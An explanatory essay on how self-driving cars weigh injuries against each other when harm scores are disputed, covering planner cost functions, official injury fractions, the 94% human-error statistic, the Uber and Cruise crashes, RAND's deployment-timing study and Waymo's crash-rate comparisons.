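# How self-driving cars should weigh harms when people disagree about how bad each harm is

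## What the car must weigh, and how the scoring of harms changes its choice

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that drives itself, without needing a human driver, within the conditions its makers designed it for. Designers call these conditions the operational design domain. One system's domain might be freeway traffic jams and another's a single neighbourhood in good weather, two examples from Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*. Engineers call such a car Level 4, a label from SAE International's standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (anywhere a person could drive). From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the complete driving task, which includes avoiding crashes or making them less severe. A Level 3 system alerts the driver to take over when, say, a snowstorm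 begins. A Level 4 system must bring the car to a "minimal risk condition" by itself, usually a stop out of the way of traffic, according to *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade association.

Self-driving cars will sometimes crash. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, points out that they are heavy, move fast, and share the road with pedestrians, cyclists, animals and human drivers, so they cannot always stop in time. Handing control to a person at the last moment often doesn't help, because human reactions are too slow, so engineers have to settle the car's response in advance. In some emergencies the car could respond in several ways, each putting different people at risk, and for Nyholm this is the basic reason why choosing the program is an ethical choice. Legal scholars took up the subject first, and papers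 in philosophy and ethics journals followed from 2014. In March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car.

The subject belongs to machine ethics, the study of how to get machines to make morally acceptable choices. One well-known answer, the utilitarian one, is to add up the harm that each manoeuvre is expected to do to everyone and choose the manoeuvre with the smallest total. This requires a number for every kind of injury, and people disagree about the numbers. Some also think that harms to different people should not be added together at all.

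### How a planner turns harm into cost

The planner is the part of the software that decides where the car goes next. In a common design, it repeats the same steps many times a second. It generates a set of candidate paths, each with a speed at every point, and checks them against predictions of where other road users will be over the next few seconds. It then scores each path by adding up weighted terms for things engineers want less of, such as the chance of a collision, closeness to people and objects, hard braking, broken traffic rules and lost time. The car follows the path with the lowest score until the planner chooses again. Engineers set the weights by hand or fit them to recordings of human driving. Some developers instead train a neural network to produce the path directly. Such a network has no readable list of weights, but the developers still determine its trade-offs by choosing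 the driving examples and the training objective.

A cost function of this kind includes a judgment about harm even when no crash is imminent. Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road. Passing with a wide gap protects the cyclist but takes the car closer to oncoming traffic, while waiting for a clear road avoids both dangers but delays the passengers. Suppose also (the numbers are invented) that waiting twenty seconds would remove a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of killing the cyclist. The engineers' weights determine whether the car passes or waits, so any weights they choose imply a judgment about whether a twenty-second delay is worse than that chance of a death. The risk in a single pass is tiny, but a large fleet repeats the manoeuvre constantly, and a hundred million such passes would be expected to kill one cyclist.

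Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, gives a similar case, in which a car must decide how heavily to brake near a crossing when a pedestrian may or may not step out. He calls the question of which values the car's decision-making algorithm ought to reflect the "moral design problem", and he sets it out with the standard model of choice under risk. The model lists the ways the world might be, which here are that the pedestrian steps out or stays put, and each action leads to a particular outcome in each of those worlds. The car's software assigns every world a probability and every outcome a number for its moral value, called its utility. The best-known decision rule multiplies each outcome's utility by the probability of its world, adds up the products for each action, and selects the action with the highest sum, or expected utility. Better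 sensors and prediction improve the probabilities but not the utilities, and Keeling insists that expected utility means nothing until someone has settled what utility is.

When the only thing at stake is injury, a simpler vocabulary will do. A harm score is a number for how bad an injury is compared with a death, which is set at 1. Expected harm is the probability of an injury times its harm score, summed over the possible injuries. For an option *a*, the total over everyone affected is

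H(a) = Σᵢ Σₖ pᵢₖ(a) × hₖ

where *i* runs over the people, *k* runs over the kinds of injury, pᵢₖ(a) is the probability that person *i* suffers injury *k* if the car takes option *a*, and hₖ is that injury's harm score. Utilitarian aggregation is the rule of choosing the option with the smallest H. Each person counts equally, which is why the formula has no term that makes one person's injury heavier than another's. This is much narrower than utilitarian ethics as a whole, which Nyholm describes as maximizing overall happiness while minimizing overall suffering. It leaves out fear, grief and everything else that is not an injury.

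### Where harm scores come from

Governments have scored injuries for decades, mostly to decide which safety rules are worth their cost. The usual starting point is the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which grades a single injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (unsurvivable). A broken thigh bone is typically a 3 (serious). People in crashes often have several injuries, so analysts label each person with the grade of their worst one, called the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale (MAIS) level. The grades only rank injuries by severity, so a 3 is worse than a 1 but not necessarily three times as bad.

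To measure how much worse one grade is than another, US officials tie the grades to the value of a statistical life, which is the total people will pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. Someone who would pay $1,000 to cut their yearly risk of death by one in 10,000 has a value of a statistical life of $10 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), updated in March 2026, sets the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

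By the department's figure, a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of killing the cyclist in the narrow road is valued at about 14 cents. Passing is therefore worth it only if saving everyone in the car twenty seconds is worth more than 14 cents in total, or roughly $26 an hour. The weights in a planner imply some such rate whether or not anyone calculates it, though many people will find this a repellent way to think about overtaking.

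Officials wanted to value nonfatal injuries by what people would pay to avoid each kind. According to the Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016), the available estimates mostly covered an average injury that causes a lost workday, with no breakdown by severity. Officials instead used quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in perfect health as 1 and a year in worse health as less. Researchers rated each type of injury by its severity and duration and calculated what share of the victim's remaining quality-adjusted life it took away. Grouping the results by MAIS level gave a fraction of a death for each grade. Analysts multiply the fraction by the value of a statistical life to price an injury, or use the fraction alone, in effect as a harm score, to convert injuries into "fatality equivalents".

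The same fractions appear in *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which oversees trucks and buses. *Value of Statistical Life 2009 Dollars*, an official analysis of a proposed US crashworthiness rule, derived different ratios from the comprehensive cost of each injury level. The table compares the two sets, with dollar values calculated at $14.2 million per life.

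| MAIS level | Severity | Fraction of a death, current | Dollar value | Older ratio, from comprehensive costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor | 0.003 | $42,600 | 0.0028 |
| 2 | Moderate | 0.047 | $667,400 | 0.0437 |
| 3 | Serious | 0.105 | $1,491,000 | 0.0808 |
| 4 | Severe | 0.266 | $3,777,200 | 0.2008 |
| 5 | Critical | 0.593 | $8,420,600 | 0.6682 |
| 6 | Unsurvivable | 1 | $14,200,000 | 1 |

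A serious injury is thus 35 times as bad as a minor one on the current scale and about 29 times as bad on the older one. Both scales are valid, but they measure different things. Comprehensive costs include things like medical bills and lost productivity, while the current fractions measure only lost health, so an analyst has to decide which of these "harm" means. Official guidance also differs on how to score a person with several injuries. The Department of Transportation tells analysts to apply one fraction per person, for the worst injury, because the fractions already average over everything that people at that level suffer. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, prints the same fractions but recommends adding up a victim's separate injuries when the details are known. Someone with two serious injuries scores 0.105 under the Department's method and 0.21 under the FAA's.

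The crash records behind such estimates are also rough. Police reports grade injuries on a five-letter scale, KABCO, which runs from K for killed through "incapacitating" and "possible" injury down to O for property damage only. FMCSA uses a statistical table to convert those letters into MAIS levels before it can assign dollar values. Engineers predicting injuries from police records would have to make the same conversion and accept its errors.

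### The blocked-lane example

The case and risks in this example are invented. A self-driving car is carrying one passenger when its lane is suddenly blocked, leaving it only three options. Option A is to brake in lane, which gives the passenger a 4% risk of death. Option B is to swerve, which gives each of two cyclists a 20% risk of serious injury and a 0.5% risk of death. Option C is to cut into the bus lane, which forces a bus to brake hard and gives each of its 30 standing passengers a 50% risk of minor injury. The example ignores all other harms.

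Three groups of people, Scorers 1, 2 and 3, score the injuries, and all of them set death at 1. Scorer 1 uses the official fractions, 0.105 for a serious injury and 0.003 for a minor one, so a death equals nine or ten serious injuries or about 333 minor ones. Scorer 2 uses the official score for minor injuries but sets a serious injury at 0.05, about half the official score, so twenty equal a death. Scorer 3 agrees with Scorer 2 about serious injuries but sets a minor one at 0.001, so a thousand equal a death.

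| | Scorer 1 (serious 0.105, minor 0.003) | Scorer 2 (serious 0.05, minor 0.003) | Scorer 3 (serious 0.05, minor 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake in lane | 0.04 × 1 = **0.040** | 0.04 × 1 = 0.040 | 0.04 × 1 = 0.040 |
| B: swerve | 2 × (0.20 × 0.105 + 0.005 × 1) = 0.052 | 2 × (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.005 × 1) = **0.030** | 2 × (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.005 × 1) = 0.030 |
| C: bus lane | 30 × 0.50 × 0.003 = 0.045 | 30 × 0.50 × 0.003 = 0.045 | 30 × 0.50 × 0.001 = **0.015** |
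| Choice | A | B | C |

All three groups are utilitarians who accept the same risks and apply the same rule, but each would send the car a different way.

If a serious injury scores *s* and a minor one scores *m*, option A (braking) totals a fixed 0.04, option B (swerving) totals 0.4*s* + 0.01, and option C (the bus lane) totals 15*m*. Swerving therefore beats braking when *s* is below 0.075, and the bus lane beats braking when *m* is below about 0.0027. The second threshold is close to the official figure, which the department prints to three decimal places as 0.003. Any underlying value between 0.0025 and 0.0035 would round to that figure, and the threshold lies inside that range, so Scorer 1 might pick the bus lane after seeing one more decimal place. With the older ratios, the totals are 0.040 for A, 0.0423 for B and 0.0420 for C, so braking still wins by two thousandths of a death.

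The three options in this example have close totals by design. If braking carried a 0.5% risk of death instead of 4%, its total would be 0.005 and every scorer would choose it. In much of driving, one path is clearly safer than the rest, and the choice of harm scores makes no difference. The scores matter when the totals are close, and in small, repeated trades like the cyclist's gap. Errors in the probabilities can also change the choice. If the passenger's true risk under option A were 2.5%, Scorer 2 would switch from swerving to braking. Engineers can reduce these errors with more crash data and better sensors, but more crash data would not settle the disagreement between Scorer 1 and Scorer 2 about how bad a broken thigh bone is.

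The official fractions are also less suited to this case than to the uses officials designed them for. The Department of Transportation warns against applying a constant value of a statistical life to risks much larger than the ones it usually deals with, because people's incomes limit what they would pay. A 4% risk of death is 400 times the one-in-10,000 risk in the department's illustration. At the current value, avoiding it would be worth $568,000 to the passenger, which is more than most people could pay. This problem affects the harm scores less, because they are based on lost years of health and the example compares injuries only with other injuries, so the dollar value cancels out. But the scores are still averages over many different injuries and victims, so they are a sensible basis for judging a regulation that affects millions of people and a cruder one for ranking three manoeuvres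 in a particular street.

### Disagreements that better scores would not settle

The three scorers disagree about how bad a harm is. But even people who agree on every score can disagree about what the car should do, so a single agreed table of harm scores would not end every conflict.

Some people will object to adding harms across individuals. Someone could accept all of Scorer 1's numbers but think it wrong to let thirty people's bruises together outweigh one person's risk of dying. That person might instead compare the largest expected harm that each option imposes on any individual, which is 0.04 for the car's passenger under option A, 0.026 for each cyclist under option B, and 0.0015 for each bus passenger under option C. On that comparison the bus lane is clearly best, although braking was best when the same numbers were added. One intermediate position, limited aggregation, allows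 harms to be added only when each is serious enough compared with the harm on the other side.

Others accept adding up the harms but dispute counting everyone's harm equally. A carmaker may owe more to the people who ride in its cars. Keeling mentions this obligation, along with responsibility for causing the collision, as something that may matter morally in real crashes. If the passenger's harm counts double, option A rises to 0.080 and Scorer 1 switches to the bus lane. In 2016 a Mercedes representative, Christoph von Hugo, told an interviewer that the company's self-driving cars would always prioritize their owners. Nyholm reports that after an outcry, von Hugo claimed his words had been taken out of context. The Department of Transportation instead uses one value for everyone, regardless of age, income or mode of travel. Counting everyone equally is a moral commitment, which the department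 adopts partly as a matter of policy, even though economists have published separate estimates for men and women, for older and younger workers, and for black and white workers.

It may also be a mistake to look only at harm. Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A nearby self-driving car can brake, in which case the motorcyclist hits and kills the pedestrians, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, who then dies while the crowd is unhurt. If only harm mattered, the car would have to kill the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks that is too demanding and that braking is permissible, which suggests a moral difference between doing harm and allowing it. Like arguments from the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, this argument rests on an intuition that a determined utilitarian can reject. The distinction would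 also matter in the blocked lane, where swerving turns a danger to the passenger into a danger to two cyclists, but the three scorers give it no weight.

In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) name three kinds of aggregation involved here. Value aggregation combines the morally relevant features of an option, such as the harms it does to different people, into one verdict on that option. Uncertainty aggregation combines verdicts across possible outcomes and rival moral views, weighting each outcome or view by its probability. Social aggregation combines many people's rankings or judgments into one collective choice.

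Every cell in the table of scorers involves uncertainty aggregation and value aggregation. Multiplying a bus passenger's injury by 50% is uncertainty aggregation, and adding up the thirty passengers is value aggregation. The cyclist's gap requires a harder kind of value aggregation, which Baum and Slavkovik call inter-value aggregation, because safety and time are different kinds of good. The table includes no social aggregation, so it ends with three answers. A manufacturer has to install one planner, so somebody must reduce the three answers to one. Baum and Slavkovik argue that social aggregation cannot replace the moral judgments already made in each column.

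## The argument that removing driver error makes roads safer

Advocates of self-driving cars often argue that drivers' errors cause nearly all crashes and that machines do not make those errors, so handing nearly all driving to machines would prevent nearly all crashes. If that were right, emergencies like the blocked lane would become very rare, and how the car scored the injuries would matter much less. But the first premise rests on a misread statistic, although a weaker version of it still holds, and the second is true of only some errors.

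### Where the 94% figure comes from

The usual figure for the first premise is 94%. It comes from a survey by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Its researchers investigated 5,470 crashes at the scene between July 2005 and December 2007, and weighted them to represent about 2,189,000 crashes nationwide. For each crash they normally recorded a single "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact. This is often the last failure in a chain. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015) reports that the critical reason was assigned to a driver in about 2,046,000 crashes, or 94%. Vehicles, the environment and unknown reasons account for about 2% each.

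| Driver's critical reason | Crashes | Share of driver-assigned crashes | Share of all crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition error (inattention, distraction, not looking properly) | 845,000 | 41% | 39% |
| Decision error (too fast for conditions, illegal manoeuvre, misjudged gap) | 684,000 | 33% | 31% |
| Performance error (overcorrecting, poor steering) | 210,000 | 11% | 10% |
| Non-performance error (mostly falling asleep) | 145,000 | 7% | 7% |
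| Other | 162,000 | 8% | 7% |

In the same document, NHTSA warns readers not to treat a critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault. *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (Mueller, 2022) describes a crash from the survey that shows why. A woman was driving downhill round a bend in the rain, near the 40 mph limit, when her car hit standing water, spun across the road and struck a utility pole. The rear tyres had no tread left. Investigators recorded the tyres as the critical reason and listed her speed, which was too fast for a wet road, as an associated factor. The crash therefore counts towards the vehicles' 2%, although slower driving might have prevented it. Likewise, the drivers' 94% will include crashes that better tyres, a better road or a lower speed limit might have prevented. Investigators also inspected the vehicles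 only from the outside, so they probably missed some mechanical faults.

Officials dropped the caveat. According to Transport Topics' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*, state agencies and the federal Department of Transportation turned the finding into a claim that 94% of serious crashes happen "due to human error", often while promoting automated vehicles. Vice quoted NHTSA's website as calling this the "one critical and tragic fact" behind the technology's potential to save lives.

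In January 2022, Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, called the 94 percent figure misleading and dangerous. She objected mainly that it relieves everyone except the driver of responsibility, including the people who design roads, build cars and write the rules. In the Streetsblog USA interview *'It Ain't 94 Percent'*, she accepted that road users' decisions cause some crashes but objected that the self-driving industry had used the number to promise that its cars would fix the problem. NHTSA removed the figure from its materials within days of her January remarks.

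Vice went further than Homendy, calling the statistic "made up" and saying that no good evidence shows human error to be the cause of most crashes. This is an overstatement. Smith's *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes* lists several older studies, including a 1979 US study whose researchers did judge causes and found that human error was a definite or probable cause in 90–93% of the crashes they examined. A crash can have several causes, so this is compatible with Homendy's point that planners and carmakers could have prevented many of the same crashes. The argument for automation only needs to start from the premise that most crashes would not have happened if the driver had driven better. The evidence supports that premise, but it doesn't follow that a machine would drive better in the relevant ways.

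### What better sensing alone would prevent

Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) used the same survey to test the second premise in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. No company ran a large driverless fleet at the time, so they used human crashes to forecast what machines would avoid. Measured crash rates from driverless fleets are now better evidence about the cars' overall safety, but the study's classification of errors is still useful.

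The researchers sorted the drivers' contributing errors from the case files into five types, and a crash could involve more than one. They then imagined that every vehicle on the road was self-driving and assumed the machines would have two advantages over people. The machines would sense hazards better, which would prevent any crash that involved only sensing errors, and they could not be drunk, ill or asleep, which would prevent any crash with an incapacitated driver.

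| Type of error | What it includes | Share of all crashes | With better sensing and no impairment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving only | Distraction, blocked view, noticing a hazard too late | 23% | Prevented |
| Incapacitation | Alcohol, drugs, medical problems, sleep | 10% | Prevented |
| Planning and deciding | Speeding, illegal manoeuvres, following too closely | 41% | Could remain |
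| Execution and performance | Wrong evasive manoeuvre, overcorrecting | 23% | Could remain |
| Predicting | Misjudging a gap or another road user's next move | 17% | Could remain |

The two advantages together would prevent 33% of crashes and leave 67%. The last three rows add up to more than 67% because some crashes involved several types of error. The 33% is probably a little low, since the survey left out crashes between midnight and 6 a.m., when drunk driving is more common.

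The largest group of remaining crashes came from drivers' choices. Speeding contributed to 23% of all crashes and illegal manoeuvres to 15%. A driver who speeds usually knows it and prefers to arrive sooner. A self-driving car with perfect sensors would also speed if its planner gave time the same weight. The planner's weights also determine how much room the car gives a cyclist. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) therefore urges designers to put safety above the rider's preferences. A car might have to go more slowly than a human would where there are many pedestrians or visibility is poor.

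RK Motors' *IIHS Study*, a car dealer's blog post, reports that some people disputed the study when it appeared. Developers can reply that they would program their cars to obey the law anyway, so it makes little sense to assume that speeding would persist. By the study's numbers, preventing every crash that involved speeding or an illegal manoeuvre would raise the share of preventable crashes from 33% to as much as 71%. The real gain would be smaller, because some crashes involved both and others might have happened anyway.

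This is a good reply to anyone who quotes "a third" as a prediction. But IIHS made a conditional claim about cars that "drive too much like people", and a developer who promises more cautious driving has accepted that claim. Obeying the law would also not be enough. The Camry was near the speed limit when it slid off the road, and a self-driving car that treated the limit as a target might have done the same.

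Caution can remove some disagreements about harm. If the car in the blocked lane had approached more slowly, braking might have been safe enough for all three scorers to choose it. But driving that slowly would make every trip longer, including the vast majority in which nothing blocks the lane. People who disagree about how bad a broken leg is may disagree just as much about how bad the delay is.

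### Errors that automation introduces

Machines also make mistakes that people rarely make. Smith points out that automation shifts some error from the driver to the designer, and two well-documented crashes show how this can happen.

The first is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk, when a test vehicle operated by Uber approached at about 45 mph. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again, and later a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored its record of where she had been,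 so it treated her as standing still or moving along the next lane and did not detect that she was crossing.

With 1.2 seconds left, the software identified her as directly in the car's path, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay because it was worried about false alarms, and it expected the operator to handle real emergencies. After the delay, the software could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit her at 39 mph. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own automatic emergency braking, but this was inactive while Uber's system was driving.

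The rule against braking hard to reduce a crash's severity was in effect a judgment about harm, whether or not anyone at Uber saw it that way, because it gave no value to hitting a pedestrian at a lower speed. A planner that minimized expected harm would have braked as hard as it could, since a slower impact is less likely to kill.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB also blamed Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. An investigator who had to record a single critical reason might well have chosen driver error, even though the software had more than five seconds to respond to a woman crossing the road.

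The Cruise crash of October 2023 involved no such operator. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The pedestrian ended up in the path of an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. This manoeuvre was meant to reach a minimal risk condition, the safe stop that a Level 4 system must be able to make by itself. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, calculates from the investigators' data that the car moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping, before any of Cruise's remote staff could assess the scene. Engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate conceded that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and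 would have checked before driving on.

Cruise described the first impact as unavoidable, but Koopman points to the investigators' finding that the car could have missed the pedestrian if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. Four seconds earlier, the software had predicted paths for her and the other car that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that the two might collide. Koopman's argument is stronger, though a person in the robotaxi's position might not have reacted in time either. The dragging is clearer evidence of a new kind of error, because most human drivers would have stayed where they were.

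Developers can correct an error like this across a whole fleet. Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history after reclassifying it, and to brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to fix their behaviour after collisions, according to NHTSA (2025). A human driver who learns from a crash improves only their own driving. But until the company finds a defect, every car running the same software has it. Two crashes are also too few to show how often machines make such mistakes, so measured crash rates are needed.

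### Deploying early or waiting

If self-driving cars crash less than people but still crash, someone has to decide how safe they must be before companies may sell them. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research organisation, compares allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

A simplified version of the calculation (not RAND's own equation) shows why the timing matters so much. The lives that self-driving cars save in a year are roughly

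lives saved = D × m × s

where *D* is the number of people who would die if humans did all the driving, *m* is the share of miles that self-driving cars cover, and *s* is how much safer they are. Take *D* as 37,000, about the number of US road deaths in 2016. Cars that cover 10% of the miles and are 10% safer save 370 lives a year. Cars that cover 80% of the miles and are 90% safer save 26,640. Most of the benefit therefore comes decades after the first sale, and an early start brings those years forward.

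RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of its scenarios in detail. In the first, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and cover 80% of US miles by 2060. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. Buyers trust these cars and adopt them faster, but the cars don't reach 80% of miles until 2070, and they save 580,000 lives by that year. The study modeled 500 such futures, varying how fast the cars improve, how fast people buy them, how much people travel and how safe ordinary cars become. Early introduction saved more lives in the near term in most of these futures and in the long term in all of them.

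The result depends on assumptions that a critic could question. The model treats driving on public roads as the main way the cars improve. If developers could learn as much from simulations and small supervised fleets, waiting would do less harm. A public backlash after a bad crash could also halt the whole industry. Kalra accepted this, and thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing self-driving vehicles, and stated that this had no influence on the work. The first scenario did not happen, as nobody could buy such a car in 2020.

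RAND also counted only deaths, which gives nonfatal injuries a harm score of zero. In the blocked-lane example, a car using that scoring would move into the bus lane, because nobody there is at risk of death. This simplification may not matter much when comparing deployment dates, if self-driving cars reduce injuries about as much as deaths.

A more basic assumption is that only the total number of deaths matters. A death that a self-driving car causes in 2025 counts the same as one that it prevents in 2060, so lives saved later can make up for lives lost earlier. This is the utilitarian rule applied to a whole country over fifty years. An obvious objection is that self-driving cars would kill some people who would otherwise have lived. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that human drivers would kill 100 people next year in a city of 100,000, and that self-driving cars would kill 90. Machines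 crash in different situations from people, so perhaps only 30 of the victims would die either way. The cars would then save 70 people and kill 60 others. It is not obvious that saving the 70 makes up for those 60 deaths, and some philosophers deny that one person's gain can compensate another for a loss.

Defenders of early deployment can reply that nobody knows in advance who those 60 people will be. If everyone in the city faces the same risk, each person's chance of dying on the road falls from 100 in 100,000 to 90 in 100,000. Everyone is then better off *ex ante*, judged by the risk each person faces beforehand, and on this view nobody has a reason to prefer human drivers. But 60 people still die because of the change, which counts against it if it is judged *ex post*, by the harm people end up suffering. Waiting would mean that 70 people die whom the cars would have saved. A regulator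 who thinks it worse to cause deaths than to allow them might still prefer to wait, but would have to justify those 70 deaths to the victims' families.

The reply is convincing when the risk falls for everyone, which is a stronger condition than a fall in average risk. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. A sober, attentive driver is already safer than that, so switching to a car that is only 10% safer than the average could increase that person's risk. Pedestrians would also face the cars' mistakes without having chosen to ride in them. If regulators allowed cars that were still worse than human drivers so that the cars could learn faster, people today would bear extra risk to benefit people decades from now, some not yet born. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, list the trade between short-term risks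 and larger long-term gains among the questions policymakers may have to face.

A 10% threshold rules out that last policy only if regulators can tell whether a car has met it. Kalra said at the time in Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, "No one yet knows how we will demonstrate that level of safety."

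## Waymo's driverless crash record against human drivers

When Kalra said in 2017 that nobody knew how to demonstrate a self-driving car's safety, no company had driven far enough to try. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, now runs taxis without human drivers in several US cities. On its website, Waymo compares their crash rate with that of human drivers on comparable roads. By the end of June 2026, the taxis had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the vehicle, with or without passengers. The company calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes involving any injury.

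These differences are far larger than the 10% in RAND's early-deployment scenario. Researchers at IIHS, the insurers' institute, used a different method and found a similar difference for injury crashes. There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than average human drivers on the streets where the cars operate, but the evidence about deaths is much more limited.

### Results by city and by road user

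The table gives crashes per million miles.

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Serious or fatal: Waymo | Serious or fatal: human | Any injury: Waymo | Any injury: human | Fewer injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
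| Austin | 21.1 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The percentages imply that Waymo had about three serious or fatal crashes where human drivers would have had 58, and about 183 injury crashes where they would have had 1,024. Some of the zeros are very weak evidence that Waymo is safer. In Atlanta, for example, human drivers would have had about two serious crashes over the distance Waymo drove, and an equally dangerous fleet would have had none about 15% of the time.

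People outside the car benefit too. Waymo counts 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian where it would expect 93 from human drivers (93% fewer), 9 instead of 65 for cyclists (86% fewer), and 8 instead of 43 for motorcyclists (82% fewer). The largest reduction is in collisions between vehicles at intersections, with 15 injury crashes instead of 404. Rear-end collisions were only 48% lower, with 88 instead of 169, probably because a careful car can avoid hitting the vehicle in front but has less control over whether it is hit from behind.

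### How Waymo makes the comparison

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires US companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Waymo takes its crash data from these reports and includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. It leaves out crashes in which its car made no contact or was sitting in a parking space, because police records of human crashes don't count such vehicles either. The "any injury" class includes every crash in which someone, inside or outside the taxi, was allegedly injured. For the "serious or worse" class, Waymo requests the police report and checks whether the officer recorded a death or an incapacitating injury. If the report hasn't arrived by publication, Waymo marks the crash as unknown, so the count of three crashes in this class could rise.

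The human benchmark combines police crash records with official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A taxi that crashes once in 100 miles has the same crash rate as each driver, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with one crash in 200 miles.

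Waymo then adjusts the human injury rate for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo divides the human rate by 0.68, which raises it from about 2.56 to 3.77 per million miles. Without this correction, Waymo's advantage would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit the cities where it operates. It doesn't correct the rate for serious crashes, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

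The other adjustment is for location, because dense areas have more crashes per mile. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If they do a fifth of their driving downtown, their average is 2.8. Taxis that do four-fifths of their driving downtown should be compared with a human rate of 5.2. Waymo makes this adjustment across many small areas, weighting the human crash rate in each by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. It can't do the same for time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

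The method is based on a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. They found significantly fewer crashes than the human benchmarks in all the outcomes they examined, including 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Waymo was not significantly worse in any of the eleven crash types. Reviewers have not examined the later website figures in the same way, although Waymo publishes the data for others to check.

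### The Insurance Institute's count

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from IIHS, addressed the reporting problem by removing trivial crashes from the driverless total instead of adding unreported ones to the human total. They read the written account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and company branding. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion.

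The researchers started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, weren't crashes or involved a car under manual control, along with two whose accounts were too incomplete to judge. They judged 159 of the remaining 736 to be reportable or possibly reportable, and 64 of these involved driverless Waymo cars. Waymo's driverless cars drove about 50 million miles, compared with 222 billion by human drivers in the same urban areas and years. Both totals exclude freeways.

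| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Waymo compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Nonfatal injury crashes | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
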